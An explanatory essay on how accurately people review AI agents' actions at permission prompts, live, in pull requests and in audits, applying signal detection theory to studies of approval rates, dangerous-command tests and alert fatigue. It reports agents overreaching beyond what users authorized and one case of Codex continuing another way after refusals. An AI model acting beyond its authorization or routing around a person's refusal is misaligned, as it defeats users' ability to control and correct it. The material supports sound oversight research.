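# How well people judge AI agents' actions live and after the fact

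## When a person can review an agent's action, and how to measure their judgment

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Agents make mistakes, so people review their actions and can allow them, stop them or try to reverse them. Some people review actions while the agent works and others do so later, and it is not obvious which group judges better. Watching each step gives a reviewer the chance to prevent harm but shows the work only in fragments, while a later reviewer sees all of it but may be too late to prevent the harm. Few studies have tested this directly with AI agents, and those are recent, but researchers have spent decades studying people who monitor aircraft, markets and medical alarms. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret without a clear account of when the review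 happens and a measure of judgment on which careless reviewers score badly.

### One task from request to result

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a developer's terminal, the window for typed commands. Suppose the developer types "fix the failing tests", meaning the small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again to check the edit.

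An AI agent works by repeating a short cycle. A language model receives the request as text and responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command or change a particular file. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, carries out the call, adds the output to the text and queries the model again, until the model responds with a message instead of another call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and points out that a single request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. For purposes of review, an action is one tool call. Because the model requests a call before the software executes it, the software can let a person review the call before it runs.

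The agent finishes the task by submitting its fix as a proposed change to the team's shared code. A colleague accepts it, and the new version goes out to customers that night, so the fix takes effect some time after the agent wrote it.

People can review office tasks at the same stages. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and handles files. Someone who sends it to buy museum tickets can edit its plan beforehand, watch the browser as it clicks, approve the payment, and check the final answer against a record of steps and screenshots. Developers also set limits and agree on plans before an agent starts, according to interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), but there is no action to judge at that stage.

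### The four points of review

In live approval, a person allows or denies a proposed action while the agent waits. Claude Code's Manual mode does this with a permission prompt. Anthropic's example, for a test run, shows a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and up to four answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this kind, yes with a switch to automatic review, and no. The reviewer sees the proposal and the conversation so far, but not the result, because the action has not run yet. They can take as long as they like and can still prevent the action. If they refuse and add a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and continues from there.

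Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" when an agent asks to run a command saves a rule that also applies in later sessions on the same project, so a few seconds of judgment can approve later actions that nobody will look at. A typical session also no longer starts with live approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person, and a developer who wants to approve each step has to choose Manual.

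In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. They see its actions and outputs as they happen, so they can notice, for example, that it has been editing the wrong file for five minutes. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the running action, but the agent sets the pace, and a command that takes half a second can finish before the person reacts. They can redirect the rest of the task, but can at most undo what has already run.

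Staged review comes after the agent has finished and before its work takes effect. The usual form in software is the pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. On GitHub, a site where teams keep shared code, the reviewer sees the description and discussion, the history of the change, the results of automated tests, and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files (GitHub, *Pull requests*). The agent's work imposes no deadline on the reviewer, though colleagues waiting for the change may. The reviewer can reject the proposal, edit it or send it back.

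GitHub adds two safeguards when its own agent, Copilot, has done the work. Copilot asks the developer who assigned the task to review the finished work, but where a project requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, and another reviewer must approve the change. Automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and keys, do not run on the agent's changes by default until a person clicks a button, which adds a small live approval to the staged review. Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let Copilot's automatic reviewer approve pull requests, so the final approver need not be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this option as off by default.

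The pull request shows why "live or afterwards" is a poor way to divide the subject. A person reviews it after the agent has finished the work but before the change reaches customers, so the review can still prevent harm. Later review can do this only when something holds the work back, as when an email sits in a drafts folder until a person sends it. Even then, it protects only against the changes being held back. If the agent altered a shared database while preparing the fix, that change took effect at once, and the diff may not show it.

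An audit examines actions that have already taken effect. The auditor can have the most information, including the full record of the session and what happened afterward, and often has the most time. How much they can change depends on reversibility, meaning how fully the effects can be undone and until when. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, which the developer can restore. But according to Anthropic, these copies do not cover files changed by shell commands or most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and by default the software deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The copies also do not cover changes to remote systems. For those changes, an auditor can repair what is repairable and tighten the rules for next time.

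The same review can be an audit or a staged review, depending on which effects are being considered. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reads the diff later. This is an audit of the edits to files on the developer's own machine, but a staged review with respect to the shared code, which has not changed yet.

### Catch rate, false alarms and what an approval rate leaves out

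At all four points, the reviewer sorts actions into those to let through and those to stop or flag. Signal detection theory is the standard account of such sorting. Psychologists developed it for people who must decide whether a faint signal is present, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for wrong or unfair outputs of AI systems.

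It starts from two rates. The catch rate H is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops or flags. The false alarm rate F is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops or flags. The theory then supposes that each action gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds form two overlapping bell curves along one line. The reviewer picks a cut-off on that line and stops everything beyond it. Two numbers describe the situation, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a common reference for computing them:

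d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves, or how different bad and acceptable actions look to this reviewer. If d' is zero, the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reviewer leans towards approval if c is positive and towards suspicion if it is negative.

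In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, a base rate of 1%. Ana and Ben each review all 1,000 actions and approve 970.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions stopped, of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Acceptable actions stopped, of 990 | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate H | 90% | 10% |
| False alarm rate F | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity d' | 3.31 | 0.61 |
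| Criterion c | 0.37 | 1.59 |

For Ana, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −2.03, which gives a d' of 3.31. For Ben, the values are −1.28 and −1.89, which gives a d' of only 0.61. Even this may overstate his skill, because someone who stopped 30 actions at random would stop at least one of the bad ones about one time in four.

The two approval rates agree because bad actions are rare. If b is the base rate of bad actions, the reviewer stops a share b × H + (1 − b) × F of all actions. When b is 1%, raising H from 0 to 100% raises that share by only one percentage point, so an approval rate depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats acceptable actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users also approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is as consistent with users who review like Ana as with users who review like Ben, so an approval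 rate alone does not measure oversight.

Plain accuracy is no better as a measure of judgment. Ana judges 97.8% of the actions correctly and Ben 96.2%, while a person who approves every action without reading it judges 99% correctly.

A high approval rate isn't necessarily a fault either. When bad actions are rare, a sensible reviewer wants strong evidence before stopping one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the best cut-off as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence should be if the action is bad than if it is acceptable before the reviewer stops it. That ratio is the odds that an action is acceptable, multiplied by what is at stake in an acceptable action (the value of leaving it alone plus the harm of a false alarm) and divided by what is at stake in a bad one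 (the value of a catch plus the harm of a miss). In the example the odds are 99 to 1, so if the stakes were equal, a reviewer should stop an action only on evidence at least 99 times more probable if the action is bad. Ana's cut-off is a ratio of about 3.4, which is right if the stakes in a bad action are about 29 times higher than in an acceptable one. That multiple seems low for deleting a customer database and is far too high for a clumsy variable name. No cut-off works well for a reviewer with Ben's sensitivity.

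The distinction also matters when performance changes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss people who catch fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. False alarms should rise if these people are losing sensitivity, but fall if they have only become more reluctant to respond. When false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, and the two explanations cannot be separated. The remedies differ, because a reviewer who cannot tell bad actions from good ones needs better evidence, while one who can but approves the bad ones anyway may need different instructions or incentives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI models that act as overseers, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of people who work with AI advice miss such shifts when they report only accuracy and agreement.

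Computing H requires knowing which actions were bad, and a log of approvals doesn't show that. Experimenters therefore plant bad actions, but usually only a few, so a reviewer may well catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so ten catches out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. People can also disagree about what "bad" means. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study often changed their idea of a correct answer while the agent was still producing it.

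### Time, information and volume

Suppose a study finds a catch rate of 20% at permission prompts and 60% in later review. Reviewers' time to think, the information in front of them, and the number of cases each had to handle all changed between the two, so extra time alone may not explain the difference.

Time is the least straightforward of these, because a permission prompt has no time limit. A developer who answers in two seconds is hurrying for another reason, such as the next prompt or wanting to get on with the job. Live monitoring does have a deadline, which is the moment the action completes.

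Two reviewers with the same amount of time can have different information. A person who approves an edit before it runs has not seen the test results, and studying the approval prompt for longer will not reveal them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the overseer is able to notice them. Later reviewers do not always have more information. Someone watching live may have seen a strange command run, while a colleague reviewing the pull request sees only the files it left behind.

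It is easy to miscount how much a reviewer has judged, because the same 200 actions may reach a live reviewer as 200 permission prompts and a later reviewer as one pull request, a far larger case. An auditor may also examine only a sample. If 10 of 1,000 actions are bad and the auditor judges a random 20 perfectly, their catch rate is 100% within the sample, but on average they will find only 0.2 of the 10 bad actions, or 2%.

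A fair test would vary time, information and the number of cases one at a time. Reviewers would judge the same command with one minute or ten, with or without the test output, and as the third case of the day or the three-hundredth. If information explains the gap between live and later judgments, a better prompt might close it while the agent waits. If the number of cases explains it, asking about fewer actions might help as much as reviewing them later.

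## Approving agent actions one at a time

Products with live approval usually prompt the user about one small step at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, covers 15 systems that prompt for approval while the agent runs, most of them for single commands or calls. Claude Code prompts for approval of shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and ChatGPT's Actions feature does so before each call to an outside service.

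Nearly all of these requests should be approved. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough proportion for OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside the company, 10,000 actions would have produced 720 permission prompts. An AI reviewer judged those 720 actions instead and refused 7. If its decisions were about right, a person would have answered roughly a hundred prompts for each one worth refusing.

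### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of human judgment under such conditions to explain why auto mode was becoming the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

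The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's AI reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The margin of error on the testers' rate is about two percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

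| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, which suggests that the classifier's misses were harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

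Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. Testers may have tired as they went on, which research on repeated warnings makes plausible. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who studies each one, so may be more likely to be in the late group. Random placement of the command would weaken this objection if every tester reached the chosen point, but Anthropic's article does not describe how the experimenters placed it or how many testers were in each group.

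The setting may also have lowered the catch rate. A tester in someone else's practice environment has no files or customers to lose, and may reasonably think that the assigned coding task is what matters. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than most real mistakes. It is also unclear how many of the testers could read an unfamiliar shell command, since the article's text describes them only as professional testers and the caption of Anthropic's chart only as paid developers.

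The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that many people approve a dangerous command when it arrives among routine prompts in a low-stakes setting. It is weaker evidence about how an engineer working on a live database would respond. Anthropic's advice reflects this, since the same article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Approval in daily use

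Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than permission prompts.

That may be right, but the two rates don't prove it. Users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and sending it back takes one sentence. If 39% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands deserved refusal, perfect reviewers would produce the same rates. Claude Code's users are willing to reject plans, so a general reluctance to say no to the agent is a poor explanation for the 97% approval rate on commands.

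Many actions also never reach a person for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program, so a rule that looks narrow permits nearly everything. About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

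New users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to Anthropic usage data reported by the news site The Decoder. The people who still answer prompts may therefore differ from those who have stopped. An approval rate for prompts leaves out the people who found prompts most tiresome, as well as the commands that everyone else has permanently approved.

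From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant harm about as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

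These outcomes come from real work, unlike those in the experiment with paid testers. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If 20 sessions in each mode did serious harm, and the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite the equal harm. In a manual session, one of the broad rules may also have allowed a harmful action that no person approved at a prompt. Auto mode sets such rules aside, which could account for some of its advantage.

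### Estimating sensitivity

Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for the testers. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts, almost all of which are presumably acceptable, so I use that figure as a rough substitute. Sensitivity is then d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88), or about 0.8. This is slightly above careless Ben's 0.61 in the earlier example and far below Ana's 3.31.

The estimate is uncertain because the two rates come from different groups of people. If the testers refused 1% of acceptable commands, their d' would be about 1.2, and if they refused 10%, it would be about 0.2. The late-session figures are ambiguous for the same reason. If false alarms fell from 3% to about 0.5% as the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, d' stayed the same and people only became more willing to approve. If false alarms stayed at 3%, d' fell from about 0.9 to 0.2.

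There are better figures for the classifier, though they come from an earlier version. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. Presumably, nearly all of those calls were acceptable. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had done more than the user authorized. Together, these rates give a d' of about 3.6. The 52 cases are a small sample, and they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. Some employees therefore caught real dangerous actions at the prompt, but we can't calculate a human catch rate because we don't know how many others they approved.

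*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in the same people. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 proposed actions, half of which were unsafe because they broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file built from the raw invoices. The request looks fine on its own because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

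The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe actions and 8.3% of the acceptable ones. Another 20 also saw the action's exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of what the agent had done. They refused 67.5% of the unsafe actions, so they still approved about a third, and they refused 12.5% of the acceptable ones. The second group was somewhat better at telling unsafe actions from acceptable ones (a d' of about 1.6, compared with about 1.3 for the first group), but they were also more inclined to refuse actions in general.

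### Overreach in everyday tasks

People without technical training can still know whether they asked for something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for those tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked. For example, the assistant proposed to buy $12 travel insurance, read recent bank transactions and permanently delete an old work timesheet. Every prompt described the action in plain words, such as "Read your private messages".

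Yan compared three arrangements. In one, 34 participants allowed or denied every action. In another, an AI model had already approved eight of the necessary actions, and 44 participants decided on the remaining ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The last 35 participants first set standing rules for whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first, or could never act. They set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

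Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, which gives a false alarm rate of about 6% and a d' of about 1.8. They blocked about 68% of the overreach on six of the seven items, but on the other, 30 of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many travelers would probably welcome it.

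Participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than participants who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so 199 of their 245 cases of overreach still reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of those (66.8%), while participants who judged every action approved 40.3% of the same seven actions. Automatic permission explained little of the difference, since "allow" rules let only 15 cases through.

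When every case is counted, including those that the rules blocked automatically, about 60% of the overreach still went ahead among participants with rules, compared with 40% among those who judged every action. Counting the blocked cases matters because participants who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original randomized sample, with only 16 people in that group, the gap was 25 points.

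These participants may have approved more because writing a rule made them feel they had already taken precautions, but the experiment cannot show this. It does show that their earlier preferences only weakly constrained their approvals. Before the simulated day, all participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group was prompted to approve an action after answering "never" to a matching question, and they approved it in 24 of them. Participants in all three arrangements reported feeling highly in control, so the interface gave them little sense of a problem.

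Seeing fewer prompts did not improve people's judgment here. The group that saw only ten prompts, seven of them about overreach, blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that saw all 18. The session may have been too short to tire people much, so fewer prompts could still help over a full working day.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

| | Share of bad actions | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' |
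|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 3%, from other users | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Yan, every action judged | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

Yan's participants caught bad actions at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's short session explains little of this gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of bad actions even early on.

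Plain language is a more plausible explanation. Anyone can understand a request to read their bank transactions, whereas a dangerous shell command may be a line of abbreviations and symbols. But catch rates can be higher than 14% even when the wording is technical. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) describes an online game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's raw commands against a clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, they missed about a third of the threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. This was an informal experiment on people who chose to play, many of whom probably knew the commands well. Their vigilance also led to false alarms. For example, they blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to clear out old build files, 45% of the time.

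The players knew their job was to find threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Yan's participants had a similar advantage. The instructions told them to decide as though supervising a new assistant, and the opening questionnaire had asked whether an assistant should read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had code to write, and the prompts interrupted them.

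When bad actions are rare, even a reviewer who reads everything also has good reason to refuse less readily. If Yan's participants kept their d' of 1.8 but became less willing to refuse, they would still catch about 47% of bad actions at a false alarm rate of 3%. For their catch rate to fall to 13.6%, they would have to refuse only about 2 in 1,000 acceptable actions. So greater reluctance to refuse can explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's testers refused almost nothing. Otherwise, the testers must also have been worse at telling bad actions from acceptable ones, either because the commands were hard to understand or because many testers did not read them.

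The kind of error probably also contributed. Yan's participants had to compare an action with a short list of errands to spot overreach, while a tester facing a dangerous command had to work out what it would do to a computer. A cleaner experiment would show the same bad actions to the same kind of people and change only the wording, or only how often the bad actions appeared.

The same average could also come from two very different groups of testers. If 17% of them read every prompt and caught 80% of the dangerous commands, while the rest approved everything, the overall catch rate would again be 13.6%. Clearer prompts would then help only the testers who read them. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results cannot show whether the testers were split this way or were all equally weak reviewers.

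### What people go by when they approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Some look mainly at one detail, such as the name of the file the agent would change.

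They base their decisions on signs of risk they can spot quickly. Of them, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Two thirds are less willing to approve an action that does not fit the task. Almost all are more comfortable with actions that only read information, although reading can do harm if it exposes a password to the agent.

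People's willingness to approve an action also depends on the environment, which matters for interpreting the 13.6% figure. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and Anthropic's testers worked in one. Some of those who approved the dangerous command may have read it, understood it and concluded that nothing there was worth protecting. Their approvals would count as misses in the experiment, along with those of people who never looked at the command.

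Quick signs work best against actions that look strange. They offer little protection when a bad action fits the task, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the auditor. They also offered little protection against the most-missed threat in the game, `npm run analyze`, which normally runs a harmless program for inspecting a project. Here, the project's settings made it send data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed this, but players still approved the command 64.7% of the time. scalex.dev suggests that they may not have read the log closely, and the familiar name gave them little reason to.

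Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes are not reliably careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

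Developers who knew the risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more freely. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review.

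Both surveys rely on self-reports, which probably overstate how well people review actions. Someone who approves a dangerous command without noticing can't report the mistake, and respondents who believe they read carefully may do so only for the first few prompts of the day.

Even a correct refusal may not prevent the harm. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. Agents are supposed to look for alternatives when a person turns them down, and the alternative is often safer. But a plain "deny" could mean "do not read my password file" or the broader "do not do anything that needs my password", and the agent has to guess which.

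## Why more warnings can mean fewer catches

Alert fatigue is when people pay less attention to warnings because there are many and most are unimportant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who oversee AI agents answer so many permission prompts that they stop looking closely at what they approve. This could explain why Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But people stop responding to warnings for at least three different reasons, although the word "fatigue" suggests tiredness.

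One reason is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that is repeated without consequence. A developer who has seen the same box forty times may no longer take in its text, even when rested and in no hurry. Another reason is workload, since someone who would read ten prompts carefully may skim a hundred because they lack the time or attention for them all. People may also ignore warnings because nearly all of them are false. A developer who knows that 99 prompts in 100 are harmless may decide that reading them isn't worth the time, even if they are alert and each prompt looks new.

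These causes can reinforce one another. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding them a habit, so that clinicians overlook the real ones too. The causes still need different remedies. A new design might regain the attention of someone who has grown used to the warnings, but it gives people no reason to read warnings that are almost never right.

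### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Suppose a filter checks an AI agent's actions and warns a person about the suspicious ones. One action in 1,000 is bad. The filter flags 90% of the bad actions and only 5% of the acceptable ones, which sounds accurate. Bayes' rule gives the share of its warnings that are real:

share real = b × H / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is bad, and a filter flags 90% of bad actions and 5% of acceptable ones. The share of warnings that are real is then 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 1.8%. Of 1,000 warnings, about 18 are real and 982 are false, because acceptable actions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1.

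Now suppose that checking a warning takes five minutes and always gives the right answer, and that a bad action takes two hours to repair. Checking all 1,000 warnings takes 83 hours and saves about 35 hours of repairs, so the person would spend about 48 fewer hours by ignoring them all. Checking saves time only if the average bad action takes more than 4.7 hours to repair, or 9.4 hours if checks catch only half of the bad actions.

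A choosier filter can make the warnings worth checking. Suppose it flags 80% of bad actions and 0.5% of acceptable ones. The original 1,000 warnings came from about 19,700 actions, of which about 20 were bad. From the same actions, the choosier filter produces about 114 warnings, and 16 of them are real. Checking these takes less than 10 hours and saves about 31, so a sensible person checks them and catches 16 of the 20 bad actions instead of none. The person catches more bad actions with this filter even though it misses more of them than the original did. In this example, extra warnings reduce catches even though nobody is tired or habituated.

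The calculation depends on the average harm, which is hard to learn from experience. If 17 of the 18 real warnings concern two-hour repairs and the other concerns a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild, the average is about 57 hours, and checking everything is clearly worthwhile. Someone who has met only the small problems would reasonably conclude that it isn't. The person who spends five minutes on a check may also not be the one who suffers if they skip it.

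### Security alerts that are rarely about real attacks

Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks, work with even lower odds. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115.6 million network alerts from one center at a supercomputing facility in Illinois and found that only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The center has nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 of these alerts a day. Software has handled some of them automatically since 2020, but nine people checking even 24,000 alerts by hand in an eight-hour day would have about 11 seconds for each one. The workload and the low odds are therefore both plausible reasons for staff there to ignore alerts.

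Most of these alerts were not detection errors. About 49% concerned legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule, and at least 27% concerned attacks that failed. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 security staff for *99% False Positives*. The staff distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", which are correct alerts about legitimate activity. For example, an alert may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the organization keeps deliberately because an old system needs it. Most permission prompts resemble benign triggers, because the agent is in fact trying to run a shell command, but the command is harmless.

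Ignoring alerts can still be disastrous. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target, in which attackers installed software to steal customers' card details. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Their skepticism about the tool may have contributed, though this is conjecture.

A person overseeing an AI agent may get only one prompt about a dangerous action, whereas a security analyst may get several chances to notice an attack. One break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed set off about 1,100 alerts, so an analyst who ignored nearly all of them could still have caught it.

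### Browser warnings in daily use

If people respond sensibly to reliability, they should heed warnings that are usually right more than those that are often wrong, and browser data fit this. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million security warnings. Warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites were almost always right, and users bypassed 7% to 23% of them, depending on the browser and warning type. Warnings about a site's certificate, which is meant to prove its identity, were often false because the site's owner had made a setup mistake. Users bypassed 33% of those in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

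The comparison isn't a clean test because the warnings also differed in wording, appearance and the harm they described. Bypass rates also depend on how often a browser repeats a warning. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome warned again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site and visits a second site nine times bypasses 90% of warnings in Chrome but 50% in Firefox.

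In Chrome, users bypassed 82% of warnings about the most common certificate error, which made up 56% of certificate warnings, but only 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which made up 18%. They also clicked through warnings about the most common error faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but a common error may also be harmless more often, in which case a sensible user would dismiss the warning quickly too.

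These field results strengthen the suspicion that the practice setting lowered the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. In a laboratory study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011), which Akhawe and Felt discuss, 80% of participants bypassed a Firefox certificate warning. In the field, users bypassed a similar warning only 33% of the time. Afterward, 46% of the laboratory participants explained that they had felt safe in the lab or had wanted to finish the task. The exact percentages are dated, however, because better warning design has led more people to heed browser warnings, according to *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018).

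### Isolating habituation

Habituation is easier to isolate because an experimenter can change how a warning looks without changing how often it appears or how often it is right. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues did this in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

In one study, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, another 20 in four different forms, such as with a red background or a zoom animation, and 20 new pictures of ordinary software. The new pictures let the experimenters distinguish habituation from tiredness, because tiredness should weaken the response to all the pictures, while habituation should weaken it only for the repeated ones.

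Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as warnings repeated, and in several regions it fell less for warnings that changed their appearance. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. An earlier scanner study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure.

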